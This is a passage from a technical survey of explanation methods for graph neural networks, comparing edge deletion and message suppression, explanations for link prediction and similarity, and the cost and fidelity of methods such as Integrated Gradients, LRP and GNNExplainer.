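| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | −0.14 | −0.71 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
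| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

With IG, the matching ranking did better in both tests in nine of the 11 combinations. The differences can be large. An area difference of 1.49 means the logit fell by about 3 more on average along the curve, because the curve covers half of the arcs.

The relative fidelity of the two IG rankings depended on how edges were removed in ten combinations, including Synth-Dist. On Synth-Dist, the message-gate ranking had higher fidelity in both tests, but its lead was much larger under suppression. In each of the ten combinations, the effect had the same sign for all ten random seeds. On BA-2Motifs, however, the estimate was positive for two-layer networks and negative for deeper ones.

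A ranking usually does best on the kind of removal it was built for, which makes comparisons between methods hard to interpret. If one method uses structural gates and another uses message gates, a test with only one kind of removal partly measures which gate matches the test. For example, PyTorch Geometric's default fidelity function would put a structural method at a disadvantage.

With GNNExplainer, the matching ranking won both tests in only four combinations. This result is weaker evidence about gate placement because the method's rankings vary between restarts. GNNExplainer also selects edges that are sufficient for the prediction, so there is less reason to expect its mask to win a deletion test.

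Di Mauro and colleagues measured the deletion area of each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer under both removals, which avoids the problem of comparing different rankings. In seven of the 11 combinations, the two areas differed by more than the uncertainty between seeds. Suppression gave the larger area in five of these and structural deletion in two, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of fidelity into the other.

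The experiment covers only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so the effect of attention can't be separated from the effect of the data. Di Mauro and colleagues added datasets and chose the logit as their main measure after an earlier run, which they discarded, but before they saw the final comparison.

### Logits, probabilities and pairs of arcs

The choice of output measure can change the result. Besides the logit of the predicted class, Di Mauro and colleagues used its probability and its margin, which is the logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. The IG ranking with the matching gate won both tests in nine combinations with the logit, eight with the margin and nine with the probability.

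The totals are similar even though individual combinations changed. On SPMotif, the matching ranking won both tests on the logit but not on the other two measures. BA-2Motifs showed the opposite pattern, with a clear effect on the probability. For the same GNNExplainer ranking on BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the larger area on the logit and structural deletion gave the larger area on the probability. The two measures can disagree because removing edges also changes the other class's logit, which affects the probability but not the predicted class's logit.

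It also matters whether single arcs or whole undirected edges are removed. The main experiment ranked and removed single arcs, so an undirected edge could lose its message in one direction and keep it in the other. A GNN trained on undirected graphs had no such one-way edges in its training data. In PyTorch Geometric's GCN layer, deleting only u→v also lowers v's degree but not u's, because the layer counts incoming arcs.

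Di Mauro and colleagues therefore repeated the IG comparison with whole edges, adding the scores of each edge's two arcs and removing both arcs together. The matching ranking did best on both tests in all 11 combinations, including BA-2Motifs. Whole edges are the better default for an undirected graph, unless the question is about which way information travelled.

### Choosing a removal

Structural deletion suits questions about a relation, such as what the network would predict if two people had never interacted. Message suppression suits questions about information, such as whether the network used what one node passed to another. Di Mauro and colleagues argue that neither is correct in general, and recommend testing both if the question doesn't settle which to use. Suppression keeps the graph intact, but like deletion it can take the network outside its training conditions, by producing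 a combination of coefficients and messages that never occurred in training.

For a molecule, suppression is usually the better choice when a chemist asks which bonds carried the information behind a prediction. Deleting a bond from the graph is not a reliable way to simulate breaking it, because the result often isn't a plausible molecule. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) tested methods that look for edge deletions that change a prediction. On the Mutagenicity dataset, one method produced 70 connected graphs, compared with about 233 expected from the original molecules. Another produced none, compared with an expected 207. Deletion also leaves the atoms' features unchanged, so an atom whose features record its number of bonds would still have the old number.

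Neither kind of removal is enough if the chemist wants to know how to change the molecule. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes adding or removing atoms and bonds as more informative than masking parts of the graph. The edited molecule should be chemically valid, and its features should be recomputed before the network runs.

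In a social network, structural deletion is often easier to interpret. In Reddit-Binary, the nodes are users and an edge means that one replied to the other. The GNN predicts whether a graph comes from a question-and-answer community or a discussion community. A graph with one reply missing is still an ordinary discussion, so deleting an edge measures the effect of a realistic change. Suppression tests whether the content of the message passed along the edge mattered, apart from the number of people each user interacted with.

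Even here, structural deletion may not remove every trace of the reply. Reddit-Binary has no node features, so Di Mauro and colleagues used each user's degree as a feature. Neither kind of removal updates this feature, so the deleted reply still counts towards the degrees in the input. To find out what the network would predict if the reply had never happened, one would also have to recompute the degrees.

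## When the prediction is about an edge

The networks explained so far classify nodes or whole graphs, while edge-level tasks make predictions about pairs of nodes. These tasks include link prediction, edge classification and edge regression, which predicts a number for an edge, such as the rating a user will give a film. The same attribution methods apply, but the prediction now depends on information passed to two nodes, and the edge being predicted may itself be part of the input.

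### Encoder and decoder

Most networks for these tasks have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is an ordinary GNN that computes a vector for each node. The decoder turns the vectors $e_a$ and $e_b$ of the two queried nodes into a prediction. *Understanding the Design Principles of Link Prediction in Directed Settings* (2025) describes the first three decoders below, and cosine similarity is another common choice.

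| Decoder | Formula |
|---|---|
| Inner product | $e_a\cdot e_b$ |
| Entrywise product | $\mathrm{MLP}(e_a\circ e_b)$ |
| Concatenation | $\mathrm{MLP}([e_a,e_b])$ |
| Cosine similarity | $e_a\cdot e_b\,/\,(\lVert e_a\rVert\,\lVert e_b\rVert)$ |

An MLP is a small neural network, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Only the concatenation decoder's output changes when a and b are swapped, so that decoder suits directed edges.

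Edge classifiers differ in whether they use the edge's own features. *Neuro-Symbolic Constrained Optimization for Cloud Application Deployment via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) concatenates the two node vectors and adds nothing about the edge, so two parallel edges from a to b would always get the same class. The intrusion detector in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also uses edge features. Its nodes are the endpoints of network traffic, and each edge is a traffic record with a duration, a byte count and other statistics.

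The prediction depends on the union of the two nodes' computation graphs. *FakeEdge*, discussed below, makes the same point for link prediction, and *Measuring What Matters* uses this union for its edge-level tasks.

A decoder that compares two separately computed node vectors can't distinguish some pairs of nodes, and no explanation can fix that. Suppose nodes u and v lie in different parts of a graph but have identical surroundings. They get the same vector, so the decoder gives the pairs {u, w} and {v, w} the same score, even if w is close to u and far from v. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) describes a remedy called the labeling trick, which marks the two queried nodes and runs the GNN on the marked graph. Some versions also label the other nodes, for instance by their distance from the pair. Edge gates inside the network don't update these labels. Borile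 and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no existing attribution method could assign scores to such distance features.

### The output, the gates and the mask

For link prediction, the number to explain is usually the raw score before the sigmoid. A positive edge score then means that the edge supports a link, even when the network predicts none. Debian's *test_gnn_explainer.py*, a test file from PyTorch Geometric, assigns the positive class to a raw score above 0 or a probability above 0.5. The cosine of two vectors without negative entries is never below 0, so passing it in as a raw score can wrongly assign a pair to the positive class.

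For edge classification, the number being explained is the logit of the predicted class, and for regression it is the prediction itself. Debian's *captum_explainer_hetero_link.py* applies Integrated Gradients to predicted film ratings, so the scores are in rating points. If the network predicts 4.2 for a film and 3.6 with all gates closed, the edge scores add up to the difference, 0.6.

Recommenders and many link predictors rank candidates, and an edge that raises every candidate's score equally does not change the ranking. To find out why b ranks above another candidate, one can explain the difference between their raw scores. Under IG, each edge's score for the difference is its score for b minus its score for the other candidate.

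Each arc needs only one gate, even if it carries information to both endpoints. Suppose that d sends 1 to c, and c passes it on to both a and b. With single-number vectors and an inner product, the output is

$$s=(\omega_{dc}\,\omega_{ca})(\omega_{dc}\,\omega_{cb})$$

With all gates at t, this is $t^4$. IG gives d→c a score of 1/2 and the other two arcs 1/4 each, because d→c helps form both vectors. With separate gates for the two endpoints, d→c would get two scores of 1/4, which add up to the same 1/2.

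GNNExplainer's masks can't be added in this way. The original method learns one mask for each endpoint, so an arc can be kept for a and removed for b. This can show which endpoint depends on the arc, but no single graph corresponds to the result. Borile and colleagues instead learn one mask over both computation graphs. Debian's *gnn_explainer_link_pred.py* also uses a single edge mask, which it trains for 200 rounds on the raw score of one pair. One mask is the better choice if the evaluation will delete edges, because deleting an edge removes it for both endpoints.

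Regression also needs a different loss, because there is no class probability to increase. A natural choice is the squared difference between the masked and original predictions.

### A predicted link worked by hand

Borile and colleagues illustrate the methods on a graph with five nodes and three edges. Node a has the neighbours x, y and z, and node b has none. The features are a = (0.5, 0.5), b = (1, 0), x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and z = (0.5, 0.5). A node's vector is the average of its neighbours' features plus its own features, and the decoder is cosine similarity.

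The average of x, y and z is (0.5, 0.5), so a's vector is (1, 1). The vector of b is (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, so its cosine is 0.707.

The edge (a, x) moves a's vector towards b's, and (a, y) moves it away. Structurally deleting (a, x) lowers the output to 0.514, deleting (a, y) raises it to 0.857, and deleting (a, z) leaves it unchanged. The table shows the fall in output under both kinds of removal, along with IG scores from message gates. It also gives these results for an inner product, for which the output is 1.

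| Edge | Cosine: deletion | Cosine: suppression | Cosine: IG | Inner product: deletion | Inner product: suppression and IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, x) | 0.193 | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| (a, y) | −0.150 | −0.125 | −0.163 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (a, z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

Changing only the decoder, from cosine to inner product, turns (a, y) from harmful to neutral under message suppression, and (a, z) from neutral to helpful. The inner product with b = (1, 0) is the first entry of a's vector. Node y adds nothing to that entry, and z adds a little. The cosine also depends on the second entry, which y raises.

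IG needs message gates here. With structural gates, the average stays at (0.5, 0.5) as all the gates close simultaneously, and the scores of (a, x) and (a, y) become infinite, as they did for the average in the previous section.

The three IG scores for the cosine add up to zero, although the output is 0.707. Completeness still holds, because closing all the gates leaves a with the vector (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (1, 1), so the cosine doesn't change. The features of a and b alone produce 0.707, and the edges' positive and negative contributions cancel.

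A mask that maximizes the output keeps (a, x) and closes (a, y). It also closes (a, z), even without a size penalty. Once y's message is gone, a's vector points closer to b than the diagonal does, and z's message would pull it back towards the diagonal. Closing (a, z) then raises the output from 0.832 to 0.857. The mask therefore gives (a, z), which is neutral in the full graph, the same value as (a, y), which opposes the link.

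### Why cosine similarity causes trouble

Masking can make nodes more similar. If a and b have identical features, a typical GNN gives them identical vectors once every edge is masked out, so their cosine is 1, the maximum. Any penalty on mask size then makes the empty mask the best one, however much the edges mattered in the full graph. A mask over the features has the same problem, because nodes without features or messages are indistinguishable. Borile and colleagues observed these empty solutions with GNNExplainer.

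For gradient methods, the difficulty comes from the normalization. Making a vector longer doesn't change its angle to another vector, so the gradient of the cosine is always at a right angle to the vector itself:

$$\sum_m e_{am}\,\frac{\partial\cos(e_a,e_b)}{\partial e_{am}}=0$$

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the two vectors, so gradient times input starts with a total of zero at each endpoint, with positive and negative contributions canceling. In a ReLU network without biases or ungated self-connections, closing all the gates together only shortens the two vectors. The cosine stays constant until both vectors reach zero, where it is undefined, and the Integrated Gradients scores generally diverge.

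Relevance propagation can avoid the zero total by treating the two vector lengths as constants and dividing up only the inner product. In the example, x then gets 0.236, y gets 0, z gets 0.118 and a's own features get 0.354. These numbers add up to 0.707, but they no longer show that y pushes a away from b.

Borile and colleagues compared two models that had the same encoder but different decoders, one using an inner product and the other a cosine. IG scores agreed far less with the known answers when the decoder used a cosine, and they report similar results for the other methods. They attribute the drop to scores close to zero. Such scores can still have the right signs, as the example shows.

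### Dividing an inner product between two endpoints

Relevance propagation has to divide the output score between the two endpoint vectors at the decoder before it can continue through the encoder. This is straightforward when the decoder concatenates the vectors, because the next layer adds their contributions. An inner product multiplies them instead, so gradient times input assigns the whole score s to each endpoint, for a total of 2s.

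One solution is to treat $e_b$ as a constant and pass all of s to a's side. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes a variant of LRP that treats products in language models this way. For links, this explains why a matches b, given b as it is. Another variant, explained in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), gives each factor half of the relevance, which suits a link where neither endpoint has priority.

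IG also gives each side half of the score if the encoder has no biases and every connection has a gate. Each vector then scales with $t^L$ and their inner product with $t^{2L}$, so each side contributes half of the gate crossings. Ungated self-connections make the split unequal. For example, if a's evidence crosses one gate and b's crosses three, a's side gets a quarter of the score and b's side gets three quarters.

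Even with exact halves, one score per edge doesn't show which messages are multiplied together. Suppose a receives (2, 0) from p and (0, 1) from q, and b receives (3, 0) from r and (0, 4) from u. The inner product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Splitting each product in half gives the arcs from p and r a score of 3 each, and the arcs from q and u a score of 2 each. Cutting the arcs from p and r lowers the output by 6, the sum of their scores. Cutting the arcs from p and u lowers it by 10, although their scores add up to only 5.

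Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, give relevance to pairs of inputs instead, with one input from each side. Their method, BiLRP, runs ordinary LRP separately for each entry m of the two vectors and multiplies the results:

$$R_{ij}=\sum_m R_i^{(m)}R_j^{(m)}$$

In the example, the pair (p, r) gets 6, (q, u) gets 4 and the other pairs get 0. Eberle and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks without biases, the pair scores add up to the output. Vectors with 64 entries require 128 LRP passes. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* describes a closely related method, integrated Jacobians, which builds the table of pairs by integrating over interpolated inputs.

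BiLRP scores inputs, but the formula also works for arcs. If $R_i^{(m)}$ is the layer average of arc i for entry m, the scores of the arcs on a's side add up to $e_{am}$ when the walks conserve relevance, so the scores of the pairs of arcs still add up to the inner product. There can be many pairs, however, and scoring individual edges then requires another projection.

### An exact split for linear recommenders

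LightGCN, a popular recommendation model, represents users and items as nodes and their past interactions as edges. Its layers only average vectors with fixed coefficients, without ReLUs or weight matrices, and its decoder is an inner product. *xLightGCN* (Johnson and Cohen, 2026) uses this linearity to calculate exactly how much each node contributes to a recommendation.

A user's final vector is a weighted sum of the starting vectors of the nodes around the user. On the user's side, the contribution of node v is its weight in this sum times the inner product of its starting vector with the item's final vector. These contributions can be negative, and they sum to the recommendation score. The contributions on the item's side also sum to the score, so adding the two sides would count it twice.

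Johnson and Cohen keep the k largest contributors by absolute value on each side, rebuild both vectors from these nodes alone, and take the inner product again instead of adding the contributions. In one example from Gowalla, a dataset of places that users visited, 15 nodes per side reproduced 1.33 of a score of 1.91, or 69%. Across 100 random pairs, a larger k explained more of the score, with diminishing returns.

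The truncation affects both factors, so the result can understate how much evidence each side retains. If each shortened vector were 83% of the original, their product would be 69% of the original product.

The method scores nodes, not the edges in its diagrams. For each chosen node it draws one representative path to the endpoint, although the node's coefficient combines all paths. The shortened vectors keep the coefficients from the full graph, so the 69% measures how much of the original calculation the chosen nodes account for. Running LightGCN on the drawn subgraph could give a different score.

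### Whether the queried edge takes part

A link predictor trains on existing edges as positive examples. If these edges also carry messages, the network can learn to detect the edge it is supposed to predict. That signal is missing when the network later scores a possible future link.

Suppose nodes a and b have features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their common neighbour c has features (0, 0, 1). Each node adds its neighbours' features to its own, and the decoder is an inner product. Without an edge between a and b, their vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the score is 1. With the edge, both vectors are (1, 1, 1) and the score is 3. IG attributes 2 of the 3 to the queried edge and 1 to the edges from c. Most of the explanation is therefore circular, because it attributes the predicted link between a and b to that same link in the input graph.

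In *FakeEdge*, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2022) describe the queried edge as having a double role, since it determines both the input and the correct answer. To remedy this, they treat every pair of nodes alike in training and testing. Edge Minus always removes the queried edge, and Edge Plus always adds it, even for pairs that have no link. Two other versions combine the vectors from both, one by averaging and the other with learned weights.

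An explanation should treat the queried edge the same way as the network it explains. Edge Minus leaves out the queried edge, so the edge gets no score. Edge Plus always includes it, so it can get a large score, but that score reflects the direct exchange of features between a and b and does not show whether they are linked. The PyTorch Geometric example avoids the problem by choosing a pair from the validation data and sending messages only over the training edges.

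The queried edge has to be absent before the network computes degrees or attention. If a GCN silences only the edge's message, the edge still counts towards the degrees of both endpoints. Dong and colleagues make a similar point about older link predictors. Adding or removing the queried edge changes a predictor based on degrees, but not the number of common neighbours.

In edge classification, by contrast, the edge is known to exist and only its class is unknown. In the intrusion detector, a traffic record's byte count is legitimate evidence that the record is malicious, and the record's own edge may deserve most of the score. The edge's features can reach the prediction directly through the edge's vector or through messages to its endpoints. A message gate covers only the messages, so an explanation should score the features separately. Otherwise the edge can look unimportant because its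 main contribution bypasses the gate.

### The tests of 2023

Borile and colleagues first tested GNNExplainer, IG, LRP and Deconvolution (a modified form of backpropagation) on synthetic graphs where the correct explanations are known. In a stochastic block model, nodes belong to groups and mostly link within them, so the evidence for a link is that both nodes are in the same group. In a Watts–Strogatz (small-world) graph, a link should exist if it completes a triangle.

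On the block model, GNNExplainer rarely selected irrelevant edges but missed many relevant ones. This fits its hindsight bias, because a few edges may be enough to identify a node's group. On the small-world graph, where only a few edges matter, GNNExplainer did about as well as the other methods. These tests assume the trained GIN had learned the rule that generated the graph. The node features were unique labels, so the network could also have memorized some of the structure.

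For real data, Borile and colleagues used citation networks from Cora and PubMed and a network of interactions between drugs. They compared each method's insertion and deletion curves with the average curve for random orders. The area score for insertion is

$$s_{\text{ins}}=\frac{A_+}{U}-\frac{A_-}{L}$$

Here $A_+$ is the area between the curves where the method's curve is above the random one, and $A_-$ is the area between them where it is below. U is the space above the random curve, and L is the space below it. If the random curve averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method's curve stays above it and averages 0.86, the score is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. A random order scores about 0, and a perfect one scores close to 1. For deletion, the two terms swap places.

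The table gives median scores for edges with a GIN encoder and an inner-product decoder followed by a sigmoid.

| Method | Cora, insertion | PubMed, insertion | Drugs, insertion | Cora, deletion | PubMed, deletion | Drugs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
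| LRP | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.23 |

Integrated Gradients did best or tied for best throughout, but its lead was sometimes small. Its insertion score on the drug network was only 0.03 above GNNExplainer's, while scores for individual links varied by about 0.3. Insertion and deletion scores are not comparable because they are divided by different areas.

Borile and colleagues tested LRP using the ε rule without walks, so their result is weak evidence about GNN-LRP. The ε rule and IG are closely related in ReLU networks without biases, so a gap as wide as 0.72 to 0.02 may come from biases or from how the software assigned relevance to edges.

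### A network that barely uses its edges

Borile and colleagues also applied the explanation methods to a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE), which learns a distribution over vectors for each node by reconstructing the graph's edges. On Cora, the VGAE distinguished real links from false ones better than the GIN, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.952 against 0.904. Yet every method ranked edges much worse for the VGAE than for the GIN, and IG's rankings were barely better than random.

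Their explanation is that the VGAE predicts links mainly from the words in the papers, while the GIN also uses the citations. If the output hardly depends on edges, removing them in any order produces nearly the same curve. An edge score near zero is then correct, because the network barely uses that edge.

The type of layer may add to the difference. A VGAE usually has GCN layers, which normalize their messages. Without that normalization, as in a GIN, each extra edge can lengthen a vector and raise the inner product. Before ranking any edges, one can check whether they affect the output by comparing the output with all the edges to the output with none. A small difference could mean that the edges have little effect or that large effects cancel.

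### Explanations of similarity

In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer GCNs without labels in four ways, including as a VGAE, and explained the cosine similarity between pairs of nodes. They then split the edges into those with scores above and below a threshold (0 for gradients and IG, 0.5 for GNNExplainer), kept one group at a time and recomputed the similarity.

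If a method is consistent, the upper part should raise the similarity and the lower part should lower it. Daza and colleagues measured this with effect overlap, which compares how often each part raises or lowers the similarity. The overlap is 0 if one part always raises the similarity and the other always lowers it, and 1 if each part raises and lowers it as often as the other does.

| Network and data | Method | Change with upper part | Change with lower part | Effect overlap |
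|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGAE, Cora | IG | 0.392 | −0.075 | 0.007 |
| VGAE, Cora | GNNExplainer | 0.103 | 0.039 | 0.504 |
| VGAE, PubMed | IG | 0.418 | −0.180 | 0.017 |
| VGAE, PubMed | GNNExplainer | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.502 |

These results qualify two findings from 2023. IG can be useful with cosine similarity, since its signs were informative even if its scores may be small. Edges can also affect a VGAE's output, since reweighting them changed the similarities substantially. GNNExplainer's results fit the earlier account of masking, because on average both halves of the graph made the nodes more similar.

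Daza and colleagues conclude that keeping the part that a gradient method scores higher always raises similarity, but their table has exceptions. For one training method on a network of actors, keeping that part lowered the average similarity by 0.009 with plain gradients and 0.087 with IG.

The test also favours signed scores. According to its formulas, it multiplies each kept edge by its score instead of leaving it at full strength, so a negative score reverses the edge's message. Part of the fall in similarity may come from this reversal, which GNNExplainer's masks can't produce. Deleting the edges outright would make the comparison fairer.

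In one example, the network gave the plant genera *Lilium* and *Dendrobium* a similarity of 0.705. IG gave the highest scores to the edges that connect them to "Plant" and "Flowering Plant". GNNExplainer marked few edges as raising the similarity, and none of them were next to either genus.

### Links in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed edges, such as a person's place of birth, and link prediction fills in the missing ones. A query gives the network a first entity and a relation, and the network ranks all entities as possible answers. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) explains NBFNet, a GNN that learns to find paths from the first entity to the answer. NBFNet's encoder depends on the query, so the same edge can carry different messages for different queries.

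RAW-Explainer trains a small network to predict a mask value for each edge from the vectors of its endpoints and relation, together with the query's first entity and relation. A random walk over the masked graph favours connected explanations. On WordNet data, explanations with 1,000 edges averaged 1.39 separate pieces, compared with 8.66 for PGExplainer.

Kubo and colleagues evaluated each explanation by running the original network on only the selected edges, from 25 to 1,000 of them, and checking how high the true answer ranked. RAW-Explainer did best at most sizes on all four datasets, although PGExplainer was ahead with 25 and 50 edges on the dense Freebase graph. GNNExplainer did well with small explanations on two datasets, but its results improved little or got worse with larger ones.

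A simple random walk from the query entities matched or beat several learned methods on two datasets, while edges chosen uniformly at random performed close to zero. Much of an explainer's lead over random edges may therefore come from choosing edges near the query. The area score of Borile and colleagues uses random orders as its baseline, so link explanations should also be compared with a simple local method.

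Small explanations are also very different from the graphs NBFNet was trained on. Kubo and colleagues found that a copy trained with randomly missing edges lost less accuracy as they removed edges, so they used such a copy while learning the masks. Its training dropped edges far from the query more often than nearby ones. The final test still used the original network, so this mismatch can affect the results.

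In their main test, edges score well if they lead to the true answer, even when NBFNet originally ranked another entity first. That works for finding evidence about a missing fact. Explaining a wrong prediction would require a mask and a test that target the entity NBFNet ranked first.

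## Cost and fidelity compared

Explaining one prediction can take two passes through the network or tens of thousands, depending on the method. Recent comparisons suggest that fast gradient scores are often about as faithful as much slower ones. Results for LRP and GNNExplainer conflict, with both methods near the top in some tests and close to random in others.

### Counting passes

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes derivatives or relevance. Explaining a prediction doesn't require derivatives with respect to the network's weights, and without them a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so each counts as one pass here.

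A graph with 30 nodes and four incoming arcs per node has 120 arcs. If a five-layer network makes one prediction about the whole graph, a walk can end at any of the 30 nodes and follows one of four arcs at each of the five steps leading there, which gives 30 × 4⁵ = 30,720 walks.

| Method | What it runs | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| LRP, or the layer average of GNN-LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
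| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 |
| Occlusion | 1 forward per arc, 1 for the full graph | 121 |
| GNNExplainer, 100 rounds | 100 forward, 100 backward | 200 |
| GNN-LRP, one walk at a time | 30,720 forward, 30,720 backward | 61,440 |

If each pass takes one millisecond, the edge gradient takes 2 milliseconds, GNNExplainer takes 0.2 seconds and scoring every walk takes about a minute. When each node also sends messages to itself, there are 93,750 walks, and scoring them all takes about three minutes.

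The settings can change this order. Di Mauro and colleagues needed 6,400 steps of Integrated Gradients (IG) for some networks, which is 12,800 passes and far more than occlusion would take here. They also ran GNNExplainer five times per graph because its results vary, and five runs take 1,000 passes. The polynomial networks of Feng and colleagues need only eight forward and eight backward passes for exact scores, though the scores are for nodes.

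Occlusion gets slower as the graph grows, whereas the number of IG steps doesn't depend on the number of edges. One remedy is to weaken many edges at once, which Kasanishi and colleagues did by adapting LIME, a general explanation method. Their version weakens random sets of edges, records the outputs and fits a linear model whose coefficients become the edge scores. On the graph of Amazon products, this took 79.3 seconds, compared with 704.6 for occlusion. Removing the five edges that each method scored highest lowered the output by almost the same amount.

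Occlusion has an advantage when many predictions share a graph. If the network in the example classified all 30 nodes, removing an arc once would show the effect on every node's prediction, so 121 passes would still be enough. IG could share its 50 forward passes among the nodes but would need 50 backward passes for each, or 1,550 passes in total. GNNExplainer would need 6,000 because it trains a separate mask for each node.

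### Memory, batching and trained predictors

A backward pass needs values from the forward pass, so the computer must store or recompute them. For edge gates, these values include the message on every arc, because a gate's derivative is the message times the gradient at the receiver. In a graph with 462,406 arcs and 64 numbers per message, the messages take about 118 megabytes per layer. Occlusion can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer.

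The 50 steps of IG don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run them as one batch. The batch uses 50 times as much memory as a single step, but takes little more time if the graph is small. Occlusion can batch its 120 reduced graphs in the same way. GNNExplainer's rounds have to run in order because each one starts from the gates the previous one produced. Only separate restarts or separate predictions can run in parallel.

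PGExplainer and GraphMask do most of their computation in training, after which explaining a prediction takes about one forward pass. Suppose that training takes 30 rounds on each of 200 graphs like the one above, or 12,000 forward and backward passes. GNNExplainer needs 200 passes per prediction, so the trained method uses less computation in total after about 60 predictions. The same point comes after about 120 predictions against 50-step IG and about 12,000 against the edge gradient. A reported time can therefore mislead if it leaves out training. *SliceGX* (2025), which explains networks one layer at a time, includes training time for every learned method.

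### The benchmark of July 2026

*Measuring What Matters* has the broadest recent comparison, covering eight explainers and ten tasks. It uses five datasets, three for classification and two for regression, and each provides one task with predictions about nodes and one with predictions about edges. For each task, the benchmark runs each explainer on 100 predictions from a two-layer GCN and 100 from a two-layer GAT. That makes 16,000 combinations of explainer, network and prediction, so most of the roughly two million explanations must be repeats of these.

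The benchmark uses four measures:

- **Stability** compares two runs on the same input. It scales both lists of edge scores to length 1 and subtracts half the distance between them from 1.
- **Effective compactness** is the number of edges, removed from the highest score down, that it takes to change the prediction. It stops at 100, and lower is better.
- **Pertinence**, the measure based on deletion curves, shows how often the explanation's order beats a random one.
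- **Time** is the number of seconds per explanation.

The table gives the average pertinence of the edge scores.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.3–1.3 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.01–0.03 |
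| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.01–0.03 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.01–0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.9–2.7 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 3.4–12.4 |

The results for effective compactness are similar. In edge classification, changing the prediction took 48.7 removals on average with IG, 50.9 with gradient times input, 63.3 with GNNExplainer and 82.9 with GraphMask.

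IG leads gradient times input by at most 0.01 in pertinence, while the standard deviations reach 0.25. *Measuring What Matters* concludes that such a small gain often doesn't justify the extra time, and recommends gradient times input as the default. It describes the slow methods as two to four orders of magnitude slower than the fast ones. The average times suggest a smaller gap, with IG about 40 times slower than gradient times input, GNNExplainer about 100 times and GraphMask 250 to 600 times. The factors for IG and GNNExplainer are close to what one would expect from their 50 steps and 100 rounds, respectively.

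The small lead is unsurprising in two-layer networks. IG and gradient times weight rank edges identically in a sum-aggregation network without biases or ungated self-connections. The GCNs and GATs in the benchmark don't meet all these conditions, but with so few layers the two rankings are unlikely to differ much.

Some of the eight explainers are also more alike than their names suggest. An edge mask starts at 1 everywhere, so for edges, gradient times input is just the gradient. Saliency is normally the absolute value of that gradient. It probably scores lower in node classification (0.68, compared with 0.86 for gradient times input) because it ignores signs, and so ranks strong evidence against the prediction as highly as strong evidence for it.

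In both regression tasks, guided backpropagation and Deconvolution have exactly the same edge pertinence and compactness as gradient times input. The two methods differ from ordinary gradients only in how they treat ReLUs, and the regression networks use leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them. Software that modifies only ordinary ReLUs would return the plain gradient for these networks, which would explain the identical results.

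### Scores below the random baseline

GraphMask scored below 0.5 on edges in all four kinds of task, and GNNExplainer did so in node regression. These scores don't prove that the explanations are worse than random, because the benchmark counts a tie between the two curves as a failure, so even a random order can score below 0.5.

The small network from the earlier sections shows how much this matters. Removing edges in IG's order lowers the output from 3 to 1, 1 and 0, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no" after the third removal. After one removal, 60% of random orders have a higher output than IG's order. After two removals 30% do, and after three 20% do. IG's pertinence is the average of these, 0.37, which looks worse than random. Most of the shortfall comes from ties, especially at the third removal, where 80% of random orders have also reached 0. If each tie counted as half a point,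 the pertinence would be 0.62.

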